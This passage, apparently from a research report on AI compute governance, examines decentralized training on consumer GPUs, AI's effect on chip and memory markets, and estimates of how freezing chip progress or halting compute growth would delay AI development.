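| Assumption | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|
| All 150 million cards | 10 million |
| Only the 3 percent with at least 24 GB of memory, averaging 0.3 of an H100 each | 1.4 million |
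| Available 8 hours a day | 450,000 |
| One owner in 100 takes part | 4,500 |
| 63 percent of a cluster's efficiency | 2,800 |

The result is still larger than DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s, which match H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. But it would require 45,000 owners of expensive cards to take part, and the efficiency figure comes from machines with better connections than most homes have.

Home machines also drop out without warning, which would stop an ordinary training run. The Pluralis run had about 60 outside machines at a time, and they left 607 times in about five weeks, or about once every 80 minutes. At the same rate per machine, a pool of 100,000 would lose one about every three seconds.

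### Training with rare synchronization

Researchers cut the traffic between machines by having each one take many training steps on its own copy of the neural network and then share only the total change in its weights, instead of exchanging gradients after every step.

For example, two machines start with the same weight of 5.0. After 30 steps on different text, the first has 4.7 and the second 4.9, so their changes are −0.3 and −0.1. They exchange and average these changes, and both continue from 5.0 − 0.2 = 4.8. The machines have communicated once instead of 30 times. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging their changes doesn't give the same result as 30 synchronized steps. Waiting longer between exchanges reduces traffic further but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

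The machines can also send less data each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position, so a block shrinks from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a reduction of about 146 times. Each machine keeps what it did not send and adds most of it to its next set of changes, so small changes that keep pointing the same way eventually get sent.

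### The largest runs over the internet

Lidin and colleagues used this method to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, on 1.1 trillion tokens. They call the run the largest collaborative one over the internet so far. By the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, it took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one and a half times as much as GPT-3. Outside estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, are around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

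Anyone could join the training run, and participants earned rewards through a blockchain. A checking program measured whether each participant's changes reduced the model's errors, then picked up to 20 participants per round. On average, 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run.

None of this happened on gaming PCs. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, which together cost $240,000 to $320,000 at Huang's prices. The model's 1,150 gigabytes of training data would just fit in the cards' combined 1,440 gigabytes of memory.

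The method would also have been too slow for a typical home connection. Each round, a participant has to download 19 compressed updates of about 2 gigabytes each, which takes 50 minutes at 100 megabits per second. Training between exchanges took 20 minutes. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round, with limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The updates look too large to download in 70 seconds at that speed, unless the limits applied to each GPU separately.

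The model was compared with earlier ones on standard tests. MMLU is an exam with four choices per question, so guessing scores about 25 percent. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Trained | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | over the internet | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | over the internet | 24.2% | 63.7% |
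| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | over the internet | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| K2 (2024) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | in a data center | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | in a data center | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B trained on about half as much text as LLaMA-2-70B and roughly matches it, but Meta released LLaMA-2 almost three years earlier. LLaMA-2 was not the best model even then. OpenAI had reported 86 percent on MMLU for GPT-4 in March 2023, with a few worked examples in each prompt. On this evidence, the best model trained over the internet was about three years behind the leading companies when it was released.

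Pluralis's training run came closer to using home hardware. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe training Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. They divided the network's layers into seven stages. The company's own machines ran the first and last stages, and outside contributors ran most of the machines for the other five. Text passed through the stages in order, so each card had to hold only part of the network.

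Passing a 4,096-token text from one stage to the next normally requires sending 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds at 200 megabits per second. Avraham and colleagues designed the layers so that each token's 5,120 numbers could be rebuilt exactly from about 51, cutting the transfer 100-fold. Machines that held the same stage also averaged only 5 percent of their weights every 20 steps, so averaging every weight once took 400 steps.

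Of the 330 machines that contributed at some point, 55 percent had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, and the rest had workstation or server cards. A machine needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit download speed. The median contributor had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, while a gaming PC usually has 16 to 32. Many of the gaming cards were therefore probably in servers, perhaps rented ones, rather than homes.

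All the machines together had a peak speed of about 40 H100s. At 63 percent of a cluster's efficiency, they did about as much work as 25 H100s in one building. The run used 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth as much as GPT-3, but it showed that training can continue even as contributors keep leaving. When many left at once around step 40,000, the model's error rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps.

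Avraham and colleagues judged the model by its training error and did not try to match the best models. The error was slightly higher than in a reference run on an ordinary cluster, though that run covered only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The reference run used the same compression, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines but not the effect of compressing the data.

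### What one card can run

A gaming card can run a finished model much more easily than it can train one, because it can run the model alone. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 50 billion weights takes up 25 gigabytes, which fits on an RTX 5090 and leaves 7 gigabytes for the text being processed. If the card reads every weight once per token, its memory bandwidth of about 1,800 gigabytes per second limits it to about 72 tokens per second, which is still far faster than anyone reads. A card with 8 gigabytes can hold a model of about 12 billion weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a free model from August 2025 with 21 billion weights, runs in 16 gigabytes.

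The strongest *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, are usually much too large to fit on a gaming card. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, which at 4 bits each would take up the memory of about eleven RTX 5090s.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on tests of hacking skills, matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. An open-weight model small enough for one card can't do better than the best open-weight model of any size, so it lags at least as far behind on those tests. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on one top gaming card lagged by 6 to 12 months on general benchmarks. Developers may tune small models to such benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use is probably longer. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is a lag of about a year, and longer for the 8-gigabyte cards that many people own.

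A limit on data centers would leave these models on their owners' disks but would probably slow the models' improvement, because companies train most of them on data-center chips. Rising card prices also slow the spread of cards with more memory. If chip production stopped altogether, owners could no longer replace cards that broke.

### Consumer cards in proposed agreements

Sastry and colleagues propose exempting small-scale AI computing from controls, and the exemption would cover consumer gaming cards. Their main reason is privacy. They recommend that controls focus on industrial-scale computing, which is easier to detect because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. They acknowledge that some dangerous systems, such as specialized military ones, might need little computing, and that governments would have to control those by other means.

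Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, leave open whether such agreements should cover gaming cards. They provisionally adopt the US export rules' definition of an AI chip. They write that if people could pool gaming cards for effective training, checking compliance would become a major problem, and monitoring the cards could cause major privacy problems. They cite cryptocurrency mining as a precedent for pooling but expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice a large attempt. They also think the risks of dangerous AI are likely to outweigh the drawbacks of monitoring, so their privacy concern might not always be a reason to leave gaming cards unmonitored.

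Scher later co-wrote a draft treaty, published in November 2025, that would require owners to register any cluster of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents and would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s have the 8-bit speed of 38 RTX 5090s or about 240 average gaming cards, so an ordinary gamer is far below the registration threshold. The machines that trained Pluralis-8B exceeded it together, although few of their owners would have exceeded it alone, so the threshold has to specify when separate machines count as one cluster. Both Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B stayed below the limit on training runs.

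Better algorithms would make any fixed threshold less effective. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 16 H100s today would need only one after two and a half years, and three RTX 5090s have more 8-bit speed than one H100. Large companies would benefit from the same algorithms, so they would probably stay ahead of anyone using gaming cards. An agreement meant to control only the most capable models could therefore exempt consumer cards for much longer than one meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability.

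## How AI demand came to lead the chip industry

Governments could more easily limit AI chips without harming other computing if those chips were only a small part of the industry. Sastry and colleagues estimated that in 2022, data-center AI chips were less than 1 percent of chips made on 7-nanometer or newer processes, and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. They are still rare by number. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* forecasts fewer than 20 million generative-AI chips in 2026, while the industry sold about 1.05 trillion chips in total in 2025. Deloitte puts the AI share at roughly 0.2 percent, but its counts give 0.002 percent, or about 1 in 50,000.

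Deloitte roughly estimates, however, that those 20 million chips will bring in about half of the industry's 2026 revenue. In 2022, AI chips for data centers earned just under $10 billion, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Evertiq's *AI data center chip demand to reach $151bn in 2029*. That was less than 2 percent of the industry's $574 billion revenue that year.

AI also uses more factory capacity than its share of chips suggests. An H100 has about 814 square millimeters of silicon, roughly eight times as much as a phone processor, so 1 percent of the chips could take up to 8 percent of the wafer area. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12 percent of the world's 3- to 5-nanometer production for AI chips in 2025. They also used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 90 percent of the capacity for CoWoS,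 TSMC's method of mounting processors and HBM stacks side by side on one base. A limit on CoWoS capacity in 2025 would therefore have affected almost only AI and the scientific machines that use the same GPUs, while a limit on advanced wafers would have affected mostly phones and PCs.

### Nvidia and TSMC change customers

According to Nvidia's annual reports, the fiscal year ending January 2023 was the first in which its data-center revenue exceeded its gaming revenue. Two years later, data-center revenue was ten times gaming revenue.

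| Fiscal year ending in January | Gaming revenue | Data-center revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $4.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 2020 | $5.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2022 | $12.5 billion | $10.6 billion |
| 2023 | $9.1 billion | $15.0 billion |
| 2024 | $10.4 billion | $47.5 billion |
| 2025 | $11.4 billion | $115.2 billion |

In the quarter ending October 2025, data centers brought in $51.2 billion of NVIDIA's $57.0 billion in revenue (NVIDIA, 2025), and gaming brought in $4.3 billion (TweakTown, *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*). A year later, data centers brought in $107.6 billion of $115.8 billion, or 93 percent (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Everything else, including gaming, came to $8.2 billion.

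Nvidia's gaming business did not shrink, apart from the drop after the mining boom, and at $4 billion a quarter it can still easily pay for new gaming chips. But gamers compete for factories and memory with other customers, from whom Nvidia earns far more.

TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Apple, AMD and many others, so its revenue reflects the change across the industry. It reports sales by type of customer. The 2024 shares below come from TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) and the 2025 figures from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*. The 2026 figures come from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Each group's dollar amount is its share multiplied by total revenue.

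| Quarter | Total revenue | High-performance computing | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | $26.9 billion | $14.2 billion (53%) | $9.4 billion (35%) |
| July to September 2025 | $33.1 billion | $18.9 billion (57%) | $9.9 billion (30%) |
| April to June 2026 | $40.2 billion | $26.5 billion (66%) | $8.8 billion (22%) |
| July to September 2026 | $46.7 billion | $31.8 billion (68%) | $9.8 billion (21%) |

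In 2020, smartphones supplied 48 percent of TSMC's revenue and high-performance computing supplied 33 percent. Over the latest year, smartphone revenue stayed almost level, and high-performance computing supplied about 95 percent of the company's revenue growth.

These shares are upper limits for AI, because TSMC's high-performance category also includes processors for PCs and game consoles. Tom's Hardware's headline on the 2025 quarter attributed two-thirds of TSMC's revenue to AI and high-performance computing, but the article gives 57 percent for the whole category.

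### How AI raises the price of ordinary memory

Phones, PCs and consoles use no HBM, yet the demand for HBM made their memory more expensive. It happened in several steps.

1. AI companies ordered more HBM, which takes more silicon than ordinary memory. Micron told investors in 2024 that a gigabyte of HBM used about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of DDR5, the usual memory for new PCs and servers.
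2. Memory makers moved wafers to HBM. If a factory with 100 wafers moves 10 of them, it makes 10 percent less ordinary memory and gains only as much HBM as 3.3 wafers of DDR5 would hold.
3. They did so because it paid. The research firm TrendForce estimated in 2024 that HBM sold for about five times as much per bit as DDR5. With three times the silicon per bit, a wafer of HBM earned 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7 times as much.
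4. Buyers competed for the ordinary memory that was left. A PC or phone cannot work without it, so a small shortage can raise prices a lot. Cloud companies accepted higher prices to secure their supply, and TrendForce expected other buyers to follow so that they would not lose theirs, as Evertiq (2026) reported.
5. New factories could not open quickly enough to help. Most of the major new memory factories will not start production until 2028.

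By 2026 ordinary memory appeared to earn more per wafer than HBM. The market researcher Counterpoint put ordinary memory at about $2 per gigabit in October, with the newest HBM heading toward $4. At twice the price but three times the silicon per gigabit, a wafer of HBM would earn only about two-thirds as much as a wafer of ordinary memory. GamesBeat (2026) reports that second-quarter HBM prices were lower than a year earlier, while ordinary DRAM prices surged. Engadget's explanation that makers follow HBM's higher margins therefore fits the start of the shortage better than its current state.

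AI demand for ordinary memory has become a second cause. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, spend much of their time running ordinary software on CPUs. According to Counterpoint figures reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026), data centers used to install one CPU for every four GPUs and now install one for every two. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, each CPU has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, almost three times as much as in the previous generation. HBM revenue nearly doubled, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because revenue from ordinary memory grew faster.

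A rule that stopped only larger training runs might do little to help PC buyers, because AI companies could keep running agents for their customers, which requires the same kind of memory chip as a laptop.

### Checking the 369 percent

DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments were 4 percent higher than in the previous quarter, according to Counterpoint figures reported by IT之家. The most quoted version of these figures treats both as increases over a year. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* presents the two numbers side by side, although they cover different periods.

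The revenue figure holds up against a second count. TrendForce put DRAM revenue at $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), and at $192.6 billion a year later, according to the Taiwanese newspaper site 聯合新聞網 in *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). That is

192.6 ÷ 41.4 = 4.65, or a rise of 365 percent

If shipments had grown by 4 percent in every quarter of that year, they would have risen 17 percent in total, and the average price would have had to rise about fourfold to produce the revenue. Higher prices still explain most of the increase in revenue, but comparing that increase with the quarterly figure of 4 percent overstates their effect.

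Memory prices rose faster than forecasters expected. In December 2025, Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* (2025) predicted a rise of 20 percent or more in the first quarter of 2026. Counterpoint then measured a rise of 80 to 90 percent, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026). Price growth has since slowed. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise only another 10 to 15 percent in the last quarter of 2026, partly because long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of all purchases and PC and phone makers can hardly pay more.

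### What other buyers pay

The contract price of one 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to figures TechRadar cites. A PC with 32 gigabytes of memory needs 16 of these chips, so the price of its memory rose from about $139 to $768. Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20 percent. Buyers are also responding by switching to smaller memory modules while suppliers serve data centers first, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*.

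The memory shortage helped Samsung earn a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, roughly $80 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, but its phone and network division, which has to buy memory, made a loss.

Gaming cards have become much more expensive. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports, from a Tom's Hardware price tracker, that the RTX 5090 sells for $4,920 above its launch price of $1,999. Taken literally, that means a price of $6,919, but $4,920 is more likely the full price, about two and a half times the launch price.

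Memory can account for only part of that increase. If the card's 32 gigabytes had risen in price by as much as the DDR5 in a PC, they would have added about $630 to its cost. Even twice that would be less than half of the $2,921 increase. The rest probably comes from scarcity, resellers and AI developers who buy the card for its memory. Consoles have also become harder to find at list price, and Engadget reports that the retailer GameStop was charging about $500 over the official price for a PlayStation 5 Pro.

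This shortage affects nearly every device that has memory, whereas the mining booms mostly affected graphics cards. It has spread from DRAM to flash memory, which stores files in phones and PCs. UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that flash revenue was about five times as high as a year earlier and that most new factories will open in 2029 or later.

Research laboratories buy the same memory out of fixed grants. A scientific simulation server with 768 gigabytes needs 384 of the 16-gigabit chips, which cost about $3,300 at the 2025 contract price and $18,400 at the 2026 price. If the rest of the server costs $12,000, the total has risen from about $15,300 to $30,400, so a grant pays for half as many servers. Universities probably pay more than the contract price because they buy in small numbers. National laboratories are in a stronger position because they order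 whole machines from the chip makers, although the GPUs in those machines have gained little speed in FP64 arithmetic.

### Who pays for new factories

TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, a budget it raised because of demand for AI, including agents. About 70 to 80 percent will go to its most advanced processes, and another 10 to 20 percent to packaging, testing and mask-making. It is also building 13 factories in Taiwan and has committed $265 billion to Arizona. AI customers are the main reason for this expansion, since high-performance computing accounts for almost all of TSMC's growth.

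Nvidia carries some of the risk of building new chip factories. Its commitments to buy supplies and factory capacity grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October 2026, mostly through multiyear memory contracts. The new total is about six times TSMC's annual budget for new capacity. A memory maker with such a contract can build a factory knowing that it has a buyer, as chip makers once could with game consoles and phones.

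Estimates for 2025 suggest that AI paid for nearly all the growth in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, but for a much smaller part of the leading-edge wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four large AI chip designers spent about $53 billion on components that year. Over half of that went to HBM, where they bought more than 90 percent of a market worth roughly $32 billion.

Phone makers also still go first on a new process. Early in a node's life the wafers have more defects, and these ruin more of the large chips. A simple formula for the share of good chips is

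yield = e^(−defects per square centimeter × chip area)

At 0.3 defects per square centimeter, a 1-square-centimeter phone processor has a yield of 74 percent, and an 8-square-centimeter AI chip has a yield of 9 percent. The true gap is smaller because designers can switch off faulty units and sell the rest of the chip, as Adaptive Solutions did with CNAPS. Apple put 3-nanometer chips in phones in 2023, while Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs of 2024 and 2025 still used a 4-nanometer process. Phone buyers thus paid for the difficult first year of a process that AI companies used later. TSMC says both phone and AI customers are interested in its next major process, A14, which it plans to produce in volume in 2028.

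### If AI demand fell

A drop in AI orders would help other buyers at first. Engadget cites an unattributed projection that AI data centers will use about 70 percent of the world's DRAM in 2026. If that is right and they cut their purchases by a quarter, 17.5 percent of world supply would become available to other buyers, increasing their current 30 percent share by more than half. The effect on the supply of advanced processors would be smaller. If all AI orders for 3- to 5-nanometer wafers had disappeared in 2025, other customers could have bought only about 14 percent more (12 ÷ 88).

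The relief would take months. Ordinary memory could reach PC makers quickly because servers and PCs use the same kind of chip. HBM does not fit in a PC, so factories would first have to switch the wafers they use for HBM back to ordinary memory. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 weeks pass between making a processor and shipping the finished AI chip. Long contracts would also slow the change. One Korean securities firm estimates that Samsung has already sold almost 80 percent of its 2027 memory output. Nvidia would have to take its share, resell it or pay to end its contracts.

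Over a longer period, a fall in AI spending could hurt other chip buyers. Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, said in July 2026 that the company will not hesitate to invest as long as there are business opportunities, which implies that it would invest less without them. Zavier Wong, a market analyst at eToro, told AFP that chip makers would quickly be affected if their biggest buyers slowed spending, whether because of financing costs or slower work on new models at laboratories (The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026)). TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a new process, build the factories and reach full production. Factories already under construction would probably open anyway, so an investment cut in 2027 would mostly affect chip production in the early 2030s.

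Without AI demand, how quickly TSMC introduced new processes would depend on what other customers could pay. At the latest quarterly rate, smartphones alone bring TSMC about $39 billion a year. In 2020, when it began mass production at 5 nanometers, its total revenue was $45.5 billion and it spent about $17 billion on factories and equipment. Other customers could therefore probably still pay for new processes, but each one costs more than the last, so TSMC might introduce them less often.

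A rough example shows how much more phone processors could cost if AI customers left. Suppose a manufacturing process costs $40 billion to develop and equip and produces 4 million wafers over its life, or $10,000 per wafer. If AI customers planned to buy half of the wafers but left before buying any, the same cost would be spread over the remaining 2 million, or $20,000 per wafer. About 600 phone processors fit on a wafer, so each would cost about $17 more. Phone makers could probably absorb that, and TSMC could also reduce the cost by building fewer factories.

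The memory makers are more exposed, because their products are much alike and prices move sharply. SK Hynix's chairman, Chey Tae-won, expects supply to trail demand by 20 percent until at least 2030, but experts quoted by a South Korean newspaper in October 2026 expect a flood of new supply in 2029. If AI demand fell just as that supply arrived, memory would become very cheap for a while. After the last collapse in prices, in 2022 and 2023, the makers cut production and investment, which left them with little spare capacity when AI orders surged.

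## Would slowing all chip progress delay AI?

In 2012, when hardly any chips were bought for AI, Gwern's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* considered whether governments could delay a dangerous technology, brain emulation, by regulating chip factories. Brain emulation is a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think. The essay cites estimates that it would need anywhere from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ FLOP per second. About 1,000 H100s can reach the low figure. Other kinds of AI might need far less if programmers found efficient algorithms, so slower chip progress would hold back brain emulation most and make it more likely that some other AI came first. Gwern asked only whether regulation could cause the delay and did not claim that it would be good.

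Gwern thought slowing all chip progress could delay AI, because so few companies made chips. About 20 manufacturers could produce 130-nanometer chips, but only five could produce 20- or 22-nanometer ones. A new factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010. Strict rules might scatter production among many small factories, but Gwern argued that this would make every chip more expensive, which would also slow progress. He added that Moore's law had survived for decades without any government trying to stop it, and that several governments had subsidized it.

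The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about AI in general in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that faster computers would probably bring machine intelligence sooner and leave less time to learn how to control it. They would also let cruder methods succeed, because more computing can partly replace understanding. Deep learning has so far fitted Bostrom's version better than Gwern's. Slower chips would now hold back the kind of AI that Gwern expected to depend mostly on software.

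Newer proposals target AI hardware directly. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. They favor eventually using it for a worldwide halt, possibly lasting decades. They list how governments could use controls on specialized chips to maintain such a halt as an open question. In March 2026, two members of the US Congress proposed stopping the construction of AI data centers.

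### Better chips, more chips and more money

AI computing can grow because chips get better, because factories make more of them, or because AI companies spend more and outbid other buyers. A freeze on new manufacturing processes and chip designs would stop only the first kind of growth. These factors multiply, so logarithms are needed to split the growth between them. If the computing used for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and price-performance improves 1.4-fold, the share that comes from better chips is

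log 1.4 ÷ log 5 = 0.21, or about a fifth

Epoch AI's *Longest training run* gives a slightly lower rate for price-performance, 1.35-fold a year, with a range of 1.25 to 1.47. The growth rate of computing is less certain. The total capacity of AI chips recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, about half the fivefold figure for the largest training runs.

| Growth in AI computing per year | Share from better chips | Range |
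|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 19% | 14–24% |
| 3-fold | 27% | 20–35% |
| 2.6-fold | 31% | 23–40% |
| 2-fold | 43% | 32–56% |
| 1.35-fold (spending stays flat) | 100% | |

Better chips account for a larger share of the growth in AI computing as spending slows, because chips keep improving regardless. When computing grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years. With a flat budget, it takes 7.7 years and comes entirely from better chips. A freeze on chip progress would therefore have a modest effect while AI companies are raising their budgets and a very large one after they stop.

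Factories' contribution can be estimated in a similar way. Suppose, as illustrative guesses, that each year a square millimeter of silicon does 1.35 times as much computing, factories make 1.65 times as much silicon into AI chips, and the largest training run gets 1.5 times as large a share of those chips. The result is 1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5 = 3.3-fold growth, of which more silicon supplies 42 percent, the larger share for one run 34 percent, and more computing per square millimeter only 25 percent. The share for one run has a limit. AI can also take wafers from phones and PCs for only so long, after which its growth depends on new factories.

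A ban on new process nodes would not stop all improvement in chips. Designers have gained a great deal of speed from shorter number formats, and stacking and packaging can add more. A 2023 essay in Asterisk estimated that three-dimensional designs could raise transistor density at least tenfold by 2030 without smaller transistors. It also calculated that training runs could grow only threefold by 2030 if memory bandwidth were the limit, although it listed ways around that limit. The essay estimated that GPT-4 took 60 to 150 times as much computing as GPT-3, and outside estimates from 2025 put Grok 4 at least ten times higher than GPT-4, which shows how badly forecasts of a hardware ceiling can go wrong.

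Companies can also train for longer, but only up to a point. A run mostly uses the chips and methods that were available when it started. Suppose these improve together at a rate *g*, and a company wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. If it trains for *d* years, it must start *d* years early and give up the improvements made in the meantime, so the run is worth

*d* × e^(−*g* × *d*)

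which is largest when *d* = 1/*g*. With Epoch AI's medians of 1.35-fold a year for chips and threefold for algorithms, *g* = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That is Epoch AI's median estimate of the longest worthwhile run. It expected the growth in training times to reach this limit around May 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029.

If chips stopped improving, *g* would fall to 1.10 and the best run length would rise to 10.9 months, because companies would gain less by waiting. The longer run would use 27 percent more computing, so companies could recover less than one year's worth of the lost chip progress, and only once.

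### If computing stopped growing altogether

Researchers test new algorithms by training models, so a shortage of computing power also slows algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes this effect in a model that predicts when AI will reach certain milestones. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines two of these milestones, an Automated Coder that fully automates coding and a superintelligence that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

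Around March 2026, in an online discussion about halting data-center construction, a developer of the model used it to make an informal estimate of what would happen if computing for both training and experiments stopped growing. The estimate used the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the project.

| Computing stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
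|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

The developer explained the nine-year delay with a simplified version of the model:

1. Ten times as much computing for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive. The developers based this on interviews and surveys.
2. Computing for experiments is growing two- to threefold a year over the period, which raises research productivity 1.3- to 1.55-fold a year. Hiring adds only 1.1- to 1.2-fold.
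3. Computing therefore supplies log 1.4 ÷ (log 1.4 + log 1.15), or about 70 percent, of the growth in research effort.
4. If computing stops growing, the other 30 percent remains. Algorithms keep improving, but their rate of progress falls gradually toward 30 percent of normal. Over the first 12 years it averages about half.
5. Larger training runs, which supply roughly half of overall progress, stop adding anything. The other half runs at half speed, so AI advances at about a quarter of its normal pace, and three years of progress take twelve.

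The date when growth stops matters so much because existing computers keep running afterward. If computing triples each year, stopping in 2029 instead of 2027 would leave researchers with nine times as much. Research also slows only gradually. If the Automated Coder is 14 months away when growth stops, most of the necessary progress happens before the shortage has much effect.

The 2039 date depends heavily on its assumptions, including a complete worldwide stop with no evasion. The simplified explanation also leaves out AI's own contribution to research, which could shorten the delay by replacing human programmers or lengthen it by making computing a tighter bottleneck. The developer guessed that these effects roughly cancel out. Other settings matter even more. The model normally assumes that each doubling of the length of coding task AI can handle is easier than the last. If every doubling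 is equally hard, the Automated Coder arrives in 2042 even without a stop.

The AI Futures Project's update for the first quarter of 2026 also reported a change in the baseline. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the new date is right, a stop at the start of 2027 would come only about 18 months before the milestone. In the earlier runs, a stop 14 months ahead multiplied the remaining wait by 1.8, and a stop three years ahead multiplied it by four. Interpolating between them gives a delay of roughly two years instead of nine. A stop in 2029 would come too late to delay the Automated Coder, though it could still slow what follows.

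The model also gives a rough estimate of the effect of freezing only chip progress. Without the 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chips, computing would grow 2.2-fold a year instead of threefold. Training runs would grow at log 2.2 ÷ log 3, or 73 percent, of their normal pace. By the rule that ten times the computing gives 2.5 times the productivity, algorithmic progress would eventually slow to about 80 percent of its normal pace. Overall, AI would advance at 76 to 86 percent of its normal speed, so three years of progress would take three and a half to four.

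A freeze on chip progress would delay AI by an estimated six months to a year, compared with nine years for stopping all growth. The estimate is probably too high for the first years of a freeze, because chip designs that are already finished would still reach the market. It would be too low if AI budgets stopped rising soon.

### Hardware overhang

One common objection to pausing AI is that chips would keep improving during the pause. Companies could then train much larger models as soon as it ended, and AI might advance faster than anyone could adapt. The computing power that builds up unused during a pause is called a hardware overhang.

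The size of the jump depends on how much chip capacity companies add during the pause. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for five years. If price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year, the same budget would buy 4.5 times as much computing power when the ban ends. That is less than one year of growth at the fivefold rate, because most of that growth came from spending. But if companies kept buying chips to run existing models, and total capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be almost 120 times as large after five years. Using it all for training would provide about three years' worth of growth at once. Without the ban, training runs would have grown about 3,000-fold if the trend had lasted, so in both cases AI would jump but still be behind where it would have been.

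Heninger (2023) searched a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies of sudden progress, several hundred graphs in all, for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*. He looked for historical cases of overhang, where something outside a technology interrupted it while its main input kept improving, and progress then caught up quickly.

The closest case of progress catching up after an outside interruption was the land speed record. The Second World War nearly stopped record-setting in 1939. Military engineers developed jet engines in the meantime, but private buyers could hardly get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, without quite reaching the old trend, before progress paused again. Optical cables showed a cleaner pattern of pause and catch-up, but the cause was technical, since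 the next generation depended on three improvements working at the same time.

Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists temporarily stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the guidelines that replaced the ban were stricter than the rules before it. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field that governments have banned. Finally, the input may stop improving if a major customer stops buying it. Progress in jet engines did not depend on racing cars, but AI was already one of the main markets for GPUs when Heninger wrote. It now accounts for more than nine-tenths of Nvidia's revenue, so a pause in AI would slow chip progress much more today.

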